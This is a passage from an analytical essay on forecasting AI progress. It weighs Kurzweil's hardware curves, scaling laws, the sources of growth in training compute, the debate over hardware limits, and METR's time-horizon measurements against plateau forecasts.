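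Their transistor prices cover 38 years, so $m = 37$, and $K$ is 0.24. For a 20-year forecast, the term in square brackets is 79.6, which gives $\sigma = 0.24 \times \sqrt{79.6/1.397} = 1.81$. The 95 percent band extends two standard deviations either way, and since $e^{3.62} = 37$, the actual cost could be up to 37 times higher or lower than the forecast. The next table also gives the band for memory chips, whose prices were more erratic ($K = 0.38$).

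| Years ahead | 95 percent band, transistors | 95 percent band, memory chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | factor of 1.6 | factor of 2.2 |
| 5 | factor of 4.5 | factor of 11 |
| 10 | factor of 10 | factor of 38 |
| 20 | factor of 37 | factor of 310 |

Suppose a forecaster in 2000 had applied this method to Kurzweil's own fitted curve. The curve rises from about 94 cps per thousand dollars in 1963 to 2.5 billion in 2000, doubling every 1.5 years on average. Continuing at that rate gives $1.0 \times 10^{14}$ for 2023, and Kurzweil's 2024 book reports $1.3 \times 10^{14}$. The match is this close partly by luck, but the result does not depend much on the period chosen. Averaging over the 20 years before 2000 gives $3 \times 10^{14}$, and averaging over 50 years gives $5 \times 10^{13}$.

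Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 was about 100 times higher than this simple one. At 23 years, the 95 percent band is a factor of 54 for transistors and about 550 for memory chips, so his forecast falls outside the transistor band but inside the memory-chip band. By this method, computers would have had roughly a 1 to 7 percent chance of doing as well as his curve. A careful forecaster in 2001 would therefore have expected a smaller miss, but should not have ruled out one this large.

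Kurzweil had some reason to expect acceleration. Farmer and Lafond note that studies of computers over long periods, including Nordhaus's and *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, found faster-than-exponential progress. But he wrongly assumed that the growth rate would keep rising on schedule. Farmer and Lafond found signs that, at horizons beyond about eleven years, progress tends to be slower than even a constant-rate forecast predicts.

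The real uncertainty may be wider than Farmer and Lafond's bands. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. They chose which to drop using the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. A trend that was about to end could therefore be missing from their test.

### Where the 2029 forecast stands

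Kurzweil's 1999 forecast of human-level AI by 2029 looked extreme at the time, but it no longer does. As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. AI has also solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and in November it helped prove the Riemann hypothesis.

In October, Epoch AI reported that two leading models, given thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, could not invent an AI training method as good as one that people had recently found. The better model's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain.

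In September 2026 Kurzweil still expected human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity by 2045, according to itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*. He deserves credit for holding to 2029 for human-level AI while many experts thought it was a century or more away, although Vinge and Moravec had published similar dates before him.

Whether Kurzweil turns out to be right also depends on what counts as a correct forecast. In 2002 he bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, under detailed rules they had negotiated. In his 2010 review he described a film he was making in which an AI fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepted that Kapor would then win the bet, but argued that his own vision would still be "essentially correct". A four-year error in a forecast made thirty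 years ahead would be small, but it would still have to count as an error in a tally of his forecasts.

If the date does prove right, that will say little about the hardware curve. Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had based most of his predictions on his price-performance chart, yet the 2029 date can survive a hundredfold error in price-performance for several reasons:

- He expected a thousand dollars to buy the computing power of a brain by 2023, so the date already included six years of slack.
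- The price limit turned out not to matter. At the current pace a thousand dollars will not buy his $10^{16}$ operations per second until about 2033, even in 4-bit arithmetic. But the same computing power already costs less than 30,000 dollars, and AI developers spend far more than that.
- Nobody knows how much computing power is needed. With Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ instead of $10^{16}$, a thousand dollars will be enough by about 2028, so an estimate of the brain that was too high may cancel a curve that was too steep.

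Kurzweil has also changed his estimate of the computing power needed to match human abilities. He told Science Friday that he had figured it would take "about a trillion calculations per second", a ten-thousandth of his 2005 estimate for the brain. If he meant a trillion calculations per second per dollar, the unit on his chart, the trend from his 2023 figure would reach that level in 2027 or 2028.

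Larger budgets and better algorithms, which the curve leaves out, have also made up for slower hardware. They can't make up for the gap in Kurzweil's original 2045 forecast, which required $10^{26}$ calculations per second per thousand dollars. If price-performance doubles every 1.7 years from the GB300's 4-bit figure, it will reach about $10^{18}$ by 2045, roughly a hundred million times too low. *Halfway to the Singularity* considers $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ more likely, which is probably too pessimistic, since the GB300 already reaches more than a third of the lower figure. Kurzweil now describes the singularity as people merging with AI and becoming a million times more intelligent, and the essay finds no quantified forecast of price-performance in his 2024 book.

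## Does more computing power make AI more capable?

More computing power makes AI more capable, but each further gain of the same size takes a larger increase in computation than the last. Cheaper chips account for only about a sixth of the recent growth in what AI developers can train. The rest comes from bigger budgets and better methods. Budgets cannot keep growing at the recent rate much past 2030, and the pace of chip improvement will then matter more.

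### The complexity brake

Paul Allen and Mark Greaves argued in *The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2011) that faster hardware would not bring a singularity by 2045, because a faster computer only runs the same software faster. They thought that human-level software required a deep scientific understanding of cognition, and that neuroscience does not advance on a schedule because discoveries come irregularly and new theories sometimes make researchers rethink what they had considered settled. They also described a "complexity brake", in which progress in understanding a natural system slows because each further step requires more specialized knowledge. Kurzweil's forecast depends on that progress speeding up.

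AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the software that this argument has to rule out: understanding the brain, duplicating it from scans, and building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought duplication would fail because a scan does not show how the parts behave. They argued against building from scratch on the grounds that AI research seemed far from the goal and faced the same brake. AI Impacts found too little in their article to judge whether progress was too slow for a singularity by 2045. Kurzweil's argument from brain scanning has the same gap, since he gave a growth rate but no threshold.

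Allen and Greaves wrote that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and that such laws "work until they don't". Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen had apparently not read his book. He compared his law to thermodynamics, in which a gas as a whole is highly predictable even though nobody can predict what a single molecule will do. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints much of the exchange.

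The comparison between research projects and gas molecules is weak. A gas is predictable because it has an enormous number of molecules whose deviations largely cancel out. There are far fewer research projects, and they share funders, factories and research trends. Farmer and Lafond's data also show that unexpected changes in technology costs accumulate over time.

Kurzweil's second, better reply was that the brain's design has to fit into the genome, which he put at tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. If every circuit were unique, as Allen had suggested, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes. The brain's roughly 100 trillion connections must therefore come from a modest number of patterns, repeated many times and then adjusted by learning. This limits how long the design can be but not how hard it is to find, since a short program can take decades to discover.

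Both sides expected neuroscience to supply the decisive ideas, but it mostly didn't. In 2012, a year after the exchange, a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin after training on two graphics chips. Such a network starts with random connection strengths, and training adjusts them to reduce its errors on examples, so its designers don't need to know how people recognize a cat. Developers later trained much larger networks on text in the same way.

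Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong that capable software requires a deep understanding of cognition, though they may well have been right about how slowly that understanding grows. Kurzweil was right that the design could be compact, though wrong about where it would come from. A few hundred lines of code are enough to define and train a GPT-type network, while GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training.

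### What a tenfold increase buys

Researchers can measure how much a language model improves when its developers train it with more computation. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that the loss $L$ falls as a power of the training compute $C$:

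$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.05} = 0.89$, a cut of 11 percent. Some of the trends in the data held over more than seven powers of ten.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refined the formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens of training text, they estimated

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}, \qquad C \approx 6ND$$

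The constant 1.69 is the loss that no model can avoid, because text is partly unpredictable. Developers can reduce the other two terms, and this takes the least computing power when they increase $N$ and $D$ in about equal proportion. The first row of the table describes Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann's team trained to test this. The other rows show what the formula predicts for larger versions.

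| Compute | Parameters | Tokens | Avoidable loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 \times 10^{23}$ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.247 | 14.4% |
| 10 times as much | 220 billion | 4.4 trillion | 0.175 | 15.5% |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.124 | 16.3% |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 0.088 | 16.9% |

Each tenfold increase in computing power removes about 29 percent of the avoidable loss, so halving that loss takes a hundredfold increase. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024 and got slightly higher exponents, which would raise the 29 percent to about a third.

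Ten times the computation gives only a small increase, from 14.4 to 15.5 percent, but a small drop in average loss can accompany a large change in what the model can do. The loss averages over all tokens, and most of them are either easy or impossible for any model to predict. The remaining gains come from the rare tokens that depend on getting a sum right or remembering who did what twenty pages earlier. The scaling law does not predict which abilities will appear at which loss.

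The formula also has a limited range. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) write in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, that scaling laws have predicted improvement very well over moderate extrapolations, but that simple ones sometimes break down. The supply of text is one possible limit, since ten times the compute calls for about three times as many tokens. Genewein's team thinks developers may get around this fairly smoothly by training models on data the models generate themselves, in simulations or by acting in the real world.

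### Linear gains from exponential inputs

Increases in computing power brought diminishing returns even before language models. Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso studied chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). Computing power accounted for 49 to 94 percent of the improvement in performance, depending on the field. But performance rose only in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, so exponential growth in computing produced roughly linear gains.

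This fits the scaling laws better than it may seem to. Over a moderate range, a small power looks much like a logarithm, because

$$C^{-0.05} = e^{-0.05 \ln C} \approx 1 - 0.05 \ln C$$

For a hundredfold increase in $C$, the left side is 0.79 and the right side 0.77.

Thompson and his co-authors concluded that progress in these fields had depended on Moore's law. As long as the price of computing fell exponentially, a field could afford the exponential increase in computing power it needed for steady gains. When the price stops falling, the same gains become exponentially more expensive.

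Ed Felten had made a similar argument about chess. For decades, the ratings of the best programs rose linearly, by about 50 points a year, while their hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. Readers objected that linear growth in ratings might represent exponential growth in skill, and Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018).

Chess ratings use the Elo scale. If one player is rated $d$ points above another, their expected score is

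$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

which is 64 percent for a difference of 100 points. Felten pointed out that one could exponentiate everyone's rating and get a second scale, which he called ExpElo. It predicts results from the ratio of two ratings instead of the difference, and the predictions are identical. On this scale the programs improved exponentially. At 50 Elo points a year, a program's odds against a fixed opponent double every 2.4 years. The same trick works for any quantity, so whether AI improves linearly or exponentially depends on the scale.

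Felten considered Elo the natural choice because chess officials had adopted it long before the argument about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. A commenter, Sami Liedes, answered that one can only rank players from worse to better, and that any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess, but thought other tasks had a clear natural measure, such as the share of pictures a program gets wrong.

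Even an error rate can be read in two ways. Suppose an AI makes a mistake in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps of a task, and one mistake ruins the task. It finishes $n$ steps with a probability of about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$, so the task it completes half the time has

$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. At an error rate of 1 percent that is 69 steps, and at half a percent it is 139. If each tenfold increase in compute cut $\varepsilon$ by 29 percent, as it does the avoidable loss, it would lengthen the task by 41 percent every time. As a graph of errors this shows diminishing returns, while as a graph of task length it shows exponential growth. (The error rate per step is not the same thing as the loss, so the 41 percent is only an illustration.)

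Someone who wants to date a singularity should therefore measure AI capability on a scale that reflects its practical consequences. Task length is a better guide than Elo to how much human work an AI can take over. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in computing could bring anything from linear to exponential growth in the abilities of the best models.

Some tasks also have a maximum possible performance, and near it performance cannot grow rapidly on any scale. Felten worked this out for chess, assuming a program that errs in 1 percent of positions and games that last fifty moves. The program plays about half its games without an error and draws those games against a perfect opponent. It therefore scores at least 25 percent, which puts it within 200 rating points of perfect play. The computer scientist Ken Regan had estimated the rating of perfect play at around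 3,600, and the best programs of 2018 were already rated 3,400 to 3,500.

Another commenter, Michael Morehouse, replied that a machine that has stopped getting better can still multiply. Felten agreed that people could make almost unlimited numbers of near-perfect chess machines, but saw no reason to want them. He is right about chess, but many copies of an AI that can do office work or research are useful. More computing power lets people run more copies, even if it doesn't make any of them smarter.

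### Where the growth comes from

The computation that goes into one training run is a product of four factors:

$$C = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilization} \times \text{time}$$

Utilization is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. For example, 100,000 H100s running for 90 days at 20 percent of their 16-bit peak perform about $1.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Developers can increase $C$ by buying more chips, waiting for better ones, using them more fully or running them longer.

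Making a training run longer soon stops being worthwhile, because a developer who starts later has less time but can use better chips and methods. If these together improve by a factor of $g$ per year and the finishing date is fixed, the best length for a run is $1/\ln g$ years. The figures below give a combined rate of $g = 4.5$ for chips and algorithms, so the best length is eight months. Epoch AI used this kind of reasoning in 2022 to argue that training runs would stay shorter than about 15 months.

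Genewein and colleagues, who draw largely on Epoch AI's data, estimate that the computation used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year over the last decade. Most of this growth came from investment in hardware, which rose 2.5-fold a year. The computing power available per dollar grew about 1.5-fold a year, consistent with the doubling every 1.7 years in Epoch AI's recent price data. Together, these two factors give 3.75-fold growth a year. Longer training runs could explain the small difference from fourfold, but it is well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

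Better algorithms add to the gains from more computing power. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by fixing a level of performance, such as AlexNet's score in 2012, and recording how much computation later methods need to reach it. That amount has fallen by a factor of about three a year for image recognition, and one recent estimate for modern AI models is a factor of six a year. Multiplying the improvement in algorithms by the growth in physical computation gives the growth in "effective compute".

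The factors multiply, so a fair comparison uses their logarithms. The table shows each factor's share of the growth under both estimates of algorithmic progress.

| Source | Growth per year | Share if algorithms improve 3-fold | Share if they improve 6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar | 1.5-fold | 17% | 13% |
| Spending | 2.5-fold | 38% | 29% |
| Algorithms | 3-fold or 6-fold | 45% | 58% |
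| All together | 11-fold or 22-fold | 100% | 100% |

Moore-type improvement accounts for between an eighth and a sixth of the growth. Excluding algorithmic progress raises its share to only 31 percent. Kurzweil's curve and the brain comparisons based on it tracked this factor, the smallest of the three.

Allen and Greaves expected software to advance in unpredictable jumps. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithmic efficiency has instead improved fairly steadily for a decade, mostly through many small changes. Breakthroughs such as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, contributed less. Progress can be irregular in each project but steady across a large field with many independent projects, an idea close to Kurzweil's gas analogy.

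Some improvements need hardly any computing and do not show up in these figures. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes work on a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test in which AI fixes bugs in real software projects. The model often misspelled the names of functions it tried to look up. Matching each misspelled name to the nearest real one raised the score from 0 to 7 percent. Adding the closing markers that the model left out around its commands raised it to 14 percent, and further repairs of this sort raised it to 24 percent. OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o scored 25 percent at the time.

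### If spending slows

Spending is the factor with the clearest limit. According to Epoch AI, buyers were spending on AI chips at an annual rate of $240 billion at the end of 2025. If spending grew 2.5-fold a year, it would exceed $9 trillion a year by the end of 2029, close to a tenth of world economic output, and chips are only part of the cost of a data center. Growth at this rate will almost certainly end by about 2030, unless AI has made the economy much larger by then.

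The next table shows how long a thousandfold increase in effective compute would take in several cases, with threefold algorithmic progress as the starting point.

| Case | Growth per year | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 11-fold | 3 years |
| Spending stays flat | 4.5-fold | 5 years |
| Spending stays flat and algorithms improve 1.5-fold | 2.25-fold | 9 years |
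| Only chips improve | 1.5-fold | 17 years |

The second row assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same pace without growing budgets, which is doubtful. Researchers need computing power to test new methods by training models, and some methods save more computing power the larger the model is. If spending stopped growing, the third row would be more realistic than the second.

Even if progress at the frontier slowed, existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues calculate that the computing cost of a fixed task would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that takes $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The price of reaching a given benchmark score has recently fallen even faster, between 5- and 13-fold a year, partly because of competition among sellers.

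A forecaster who counts only improvements in chips will underestimate how fast AI advances while budgets are growing. One who extends the recent growth in total computing power into the 2030s will overestimate it.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Even the modest contribution from chips may be ending, as Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute for AI argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025). He is an expert on running AI models with short number formats, which makes his view of the hardware more credible.

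His argument starts from the fact that a chip has to move data to the circuits that process it. Smaller transistors make the processing efficient but help much less with moving data, so memory already takes up most of a chip's area. Adding more arithmetic circuits is easy, but they would sit idle waiting for data.

Dettmers thinks that GPUs reached their best performance for the money around 2018 and have since improved only through features that can each be added once. He lists 16-bit numbers, tensor cores, stacked memory, a unit for moving data more efficiently, and then 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. He thinks few such features remain after 4-bit numbers, and he expected improvements in how whole racks of chips work together to run out in 2026 or 2027.

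He also claims, more generally, that linear progress takes exponential resources, because related ideas overlap and each refinement of a method adds less than the one before. On his account, scaling was affordable because GPUs were getting exponentially cheaper. With that trend over, he gave scaling one or two more years before further gains became physically infeasible. His argument applies the conclusion of Thompson and his co-authors to AI, and it resembles the complexity brake.

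Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, replied a week later. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes his argument:

- Recent training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4, often used only about 20 percent of their chips' peak speed. When models answer users, the figure is often below 10 percent. Better software could recover much of the rest.
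- The models of late 2025 had learned on older hardware, and clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest chips had yet to show their effect.
- AI was already useful for demanding work, such as writing fast GPU programs under human guidance.

Price data contradict Dettmers's date of 2018. NVIDIA's V100, released in 2017, performed a little over $10^{13}$ 16-bit operations per second per thousand dollars at its 2020 price. The GB300 of 2025 performs $6 \times 10^{13}$, five to six times as many in the same format. Three of the six features on his list had also arrived by 2017, so they cannot explain gains after 2018.

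He is closer to the truth about the rate. A five- to sixfold improvement in eight years is one doubling every three years or slightly more. That is far slower than the doubling every 1.7 years that Epoch AI found when it included the short formats. NVIDIA's Rubin continues the pattern, since it improved far more in 4-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit. If developers cannot go below 4 bits, the slower rate is the one to extrapolate.

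Fu's unused 80 percent of chip capacity is real, but engineers can recover it only once. Going from 20 percent utilization to 100 percent would be a fivefold gain, equal to about fourteen months of growth in training compute at the recent rate. No system gets near 100 percent, and chips sit idle largely because they are waiting for data, which is the problem Dettmers describes.

The progress of AI models in 2026 has favored Fu over Dettmers, who had suggested that Google's Gemini might mark a plateau after which nobody would see meaningful improvement. Genewein and colleagues list AI results from 2026 that include a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can become infinite in finite time, and the translation of Bun, a 500,000-line software project, into another programming language in under two weeks. Scaling has also continued, with the record for computing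 capacity at a single data center doubling every seven months. Developers have not published enough to show how much of the improvement came from larger training runs and how much from better methods, so Dettmers could still be right that scale matters less than it did.

The two have more in common than their titles suggest. In a later joint interview, *The End of GPU Scaling*, both stressed how useful AI agents are to people who direct them well. Their suggestions for what to watch in 2026 included more varied hardware, small specialized models and alternatives to the transformer.

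Slow improvement in chips has done little to hold back AI so far because developers bought more of them. Once budgets level off, the difference between the two hardware rates will matter much more. If spending and algorithms stay the same and computing per dollar doubles every three years, a thousandfold increase in training compute would take about 30 years, compared with 17 at the faster rate.

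## What do direct measurements of AI capability show?

The length of the software tasks that AI can complete has grown exponentially since 2019, and since 2023 it has doubled roughly every four months. A forecast that this growth would level off in 2026 has failed, but there is no good evidence that the doubling time is still shrinking. The measurements mostly cover tasks whose results a program can check, and AI does much worse on work that takes judgment.

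Forecasters turned to direct measurements of AI capability because these measurements avoid two problems with hardware curves. A hardware curve tracks only one input to AI, and a fairly small one. Forecasting from it also requires an estimate of the computing power that human-level AI needs, and these estimates range over twelve powers of ten. Ordinary test scores are of limited use as a measure of capability because they stop at 100 percent, while task length has no upper limit.

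### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025. According to its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

METR uses tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score automatically. It pays professionals to attempt them, with the same instructions the AI gets, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of the task. Each AI then attempts every task six times, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. For each AI, METR fits a curve to the successes and failures. If $p$ is the probability that the AI completes a task that takes a person the time $t$, then

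$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta \log_2\frac{h}{t}$$

At $t = h$ the right side is zero and $p$ is one half, so $h$ is the 50 percent time horizon. The number $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Finally, METR plots the horizons on a logarithmic scale against the models' release dates. METR doesn't use the release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method doesn't assume that horizons grow over time.

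*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes. These two points give a $\beta$ of about 0.56. On the same curve, GPT-5 would complete an eight-hour task about 27 percent of the time and reach 99 percent only on tasks of half a minute or less. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks.

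The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times come from people new to the project, so a two-hour task takes a freelancer or a new hire two hours, but may take less time for someone who already knows the code.

### The measurements up to November 2026

In January 2026 METR enlarged its set of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* compares the results:

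| | March 2025 tasks | January 2026 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of eight hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in parentheses are confidence intervals. The trend since 2023 became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent. The doubling time therefore depends somewhat on which tasks METR chooses.

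The horizons of individual models are much less certain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in the January data, had a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. Few tasks are long enough to test such a model. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks and used estimates for the rest.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error. The analysis did not test whether METR hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

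An error in the measured level of AI capability shifts a projected date less than an error in the pace of growth. An error of a factor of 2.3 in the level is 1.2 doublings, which moves the date by about five months at 131 days per doubling. A working month of 167 hours is five doublings beyond Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AI would reach that level in mid-2028 if each doubling takes 196 days, in September 2027 if it takes 131, and in February 2027 if it takes 89.

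By May 2026, models had become too capable for METR's existing tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements using much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The doubling time was about 3.6 months.

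### The plateau forecast

METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR did not rely on logistic fits because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed exponential growth in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They fitted an S-curve (sigmoid) to the 15 record-setting models in METR's data up to November 2025. The curve's inflection point, where growth stops speeding up, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out in February.

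They also proposed an explanation. Developers had first improved the basic language model, and from September 2024 they added training in step-by-step reasoning. Ge and colleagues gave each technology its own S-curve and multiplied the two:

$$h = \gamma_1\, b(d)\,\bigl[1 + \gamma_2\, r(d)\bigr]$$

Here $d$ is the release date, $b$ describes the basic model, and $r$ describes its reasoning and is zero for models without reasoning. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for $b$ and June 2026 for $r$. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

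Ge and colleagues also proved that a product of staggered S-curves keeps growing until the last curve levels off. This resembles Kurzweil's chain of technologies, except that nothing guarantees a new technology will follow the last one. In their model the exponential growth rate falls as each technology matures, so the doubling time should have lengthened, but METR's estimates show it getting shorter after 2023.

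The argument for the simple S-curve was that it fit the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. These errors are in squared minutes, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 for the exponential. Five minutes is small next to GPT-5's horizon but about as large as GPT-4's. METR had fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats a twofold miss the same whether the horizon is short or long, so scoring in minutes favored the S-curve.

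Ge and colleagues conceded that this made the comparison unfair. They also noted that their two-part model had more parameters than METR's, and that they had tested every curve on the data used to fit it. They considered both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible.

The simple S-curve failed less than two weeks after the date on the paper. It had its inflection point in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of a little over an hour and a half. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the implied ceiling was between three and four hours. METR then put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and even the low end of its interval, 5.3 hours, was above that ceiling.

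The two-part model lasted longer. By June 2026 both of its S-curves were at least halfway to their ceilings, so under the model the horizon could at most quadruple after that. METR's older trend gives a horizon of a little over six hours for July, which puts the plateau at 26 hours or less, well below a working week.

### Has growth been faster than exponential?

Some forecasters expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in 2025, included a curve that showed this. A commenter under tdo's post read the curve as predicting an 80 percent horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, almost ten times GPT-5's. The best model that year had a 50 percent horizon of about five hours, so its 80 percent horizon was almost certainly far below four hours.

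Ryan Greenblatt had thought that models might reach an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. When they didn't, he concluded in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that progress was only somewhat faster than before. He estimated that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

Later forecasts were too low instead. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80 percent chance that it would be below 40 hours. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called this forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), a post on her blog Planned Obsolescence, and raised her guess to more than 100 hours.

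The next table compares the forecasts with the reported result. The rows with doubling times start from Opus 4.5 and run to METR's update on November 20, 2026.

| Forecast | 50 percent horizon in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Simple S-curve (Ge and colleagues) | under 4 hours |
| Doubling every 196 days | 19 hours |
| Cotra's January median, for the end of the year | 24 hours |
| Two-part model (Ge and colleagues) | at most 26 hours |
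| Doubling every 131 days | 36 hours |
| Doubling every 89 days | 89 hours |
| Cotra's March guess, for the end of the year | over 100 hours |
| Reported result | about a working week, or 40 hours |

The result is closest to the trend since 2023, though the comparison is rough because "about a week" is imprecise and METR changed the tasks again. The result is still evidence against the plateau and against the old seven-month doubling time. It is also evidence against steady acceleration, because the latest doubling time of 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for the period since 2024.

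The data better fit a single speed-up, probably caused by reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up in three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. It found none in WeirdML V2, which tests models without outside tools, but it had only a year of data from before reasoning models to compare against.

One result does suggest faster progress. *Think Fast*, a study with data up to April 2026, estimated the horizon of models that answer without writing out their reasoning. It forecast that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra is already at about 30 minutes. One model this far above the trend could mark the start of an acceleration or be another one-time jump.

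### Checkable tasks and ordinary work

Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers and works best when a program can check them. METR's November update therefore included tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests for METR, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

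METR (2026) drew the same distinction after testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. METR found a substantial improvement on checkable tasks but thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google have published on work inside their own companies. Extrapolating the chart with the help of another index gave an 80 percent horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. This was 133 times the figure from OpenAI's internal data (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure from Google's (about 9 minutes).

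Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation. For GPT-5, the 80 percent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 percent horizon. If that ratio still holds, a working week at 50 percent means about 8 hours at 80 percent, not 26.7. Even 8 hours is 40 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short period, but if the pattern continues, the trend on METR's tasks will give dates that are too early for ordinary work.

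### Combining benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models score near zero and later ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI introduced in 2025, combines many of them. Like METR's horizon, it uses item-response theory, a method for estimating the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of questions together. A simple version is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

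where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty, and $a$ how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The table shows three imaginary models on an easy benchmark ($D = 0$) and a hard one ($D = 4$), with $a = 1$ for both.

| Capability $C$ | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 27% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% |

The third model seems hardly better than the second on the easy benchmark, but much better on the hard one. Because all three models have scores on both benchmarks, a statistician can put the two benchmarks on one scale. The resulting index has no ceiling as long as people keep writing harder tests.

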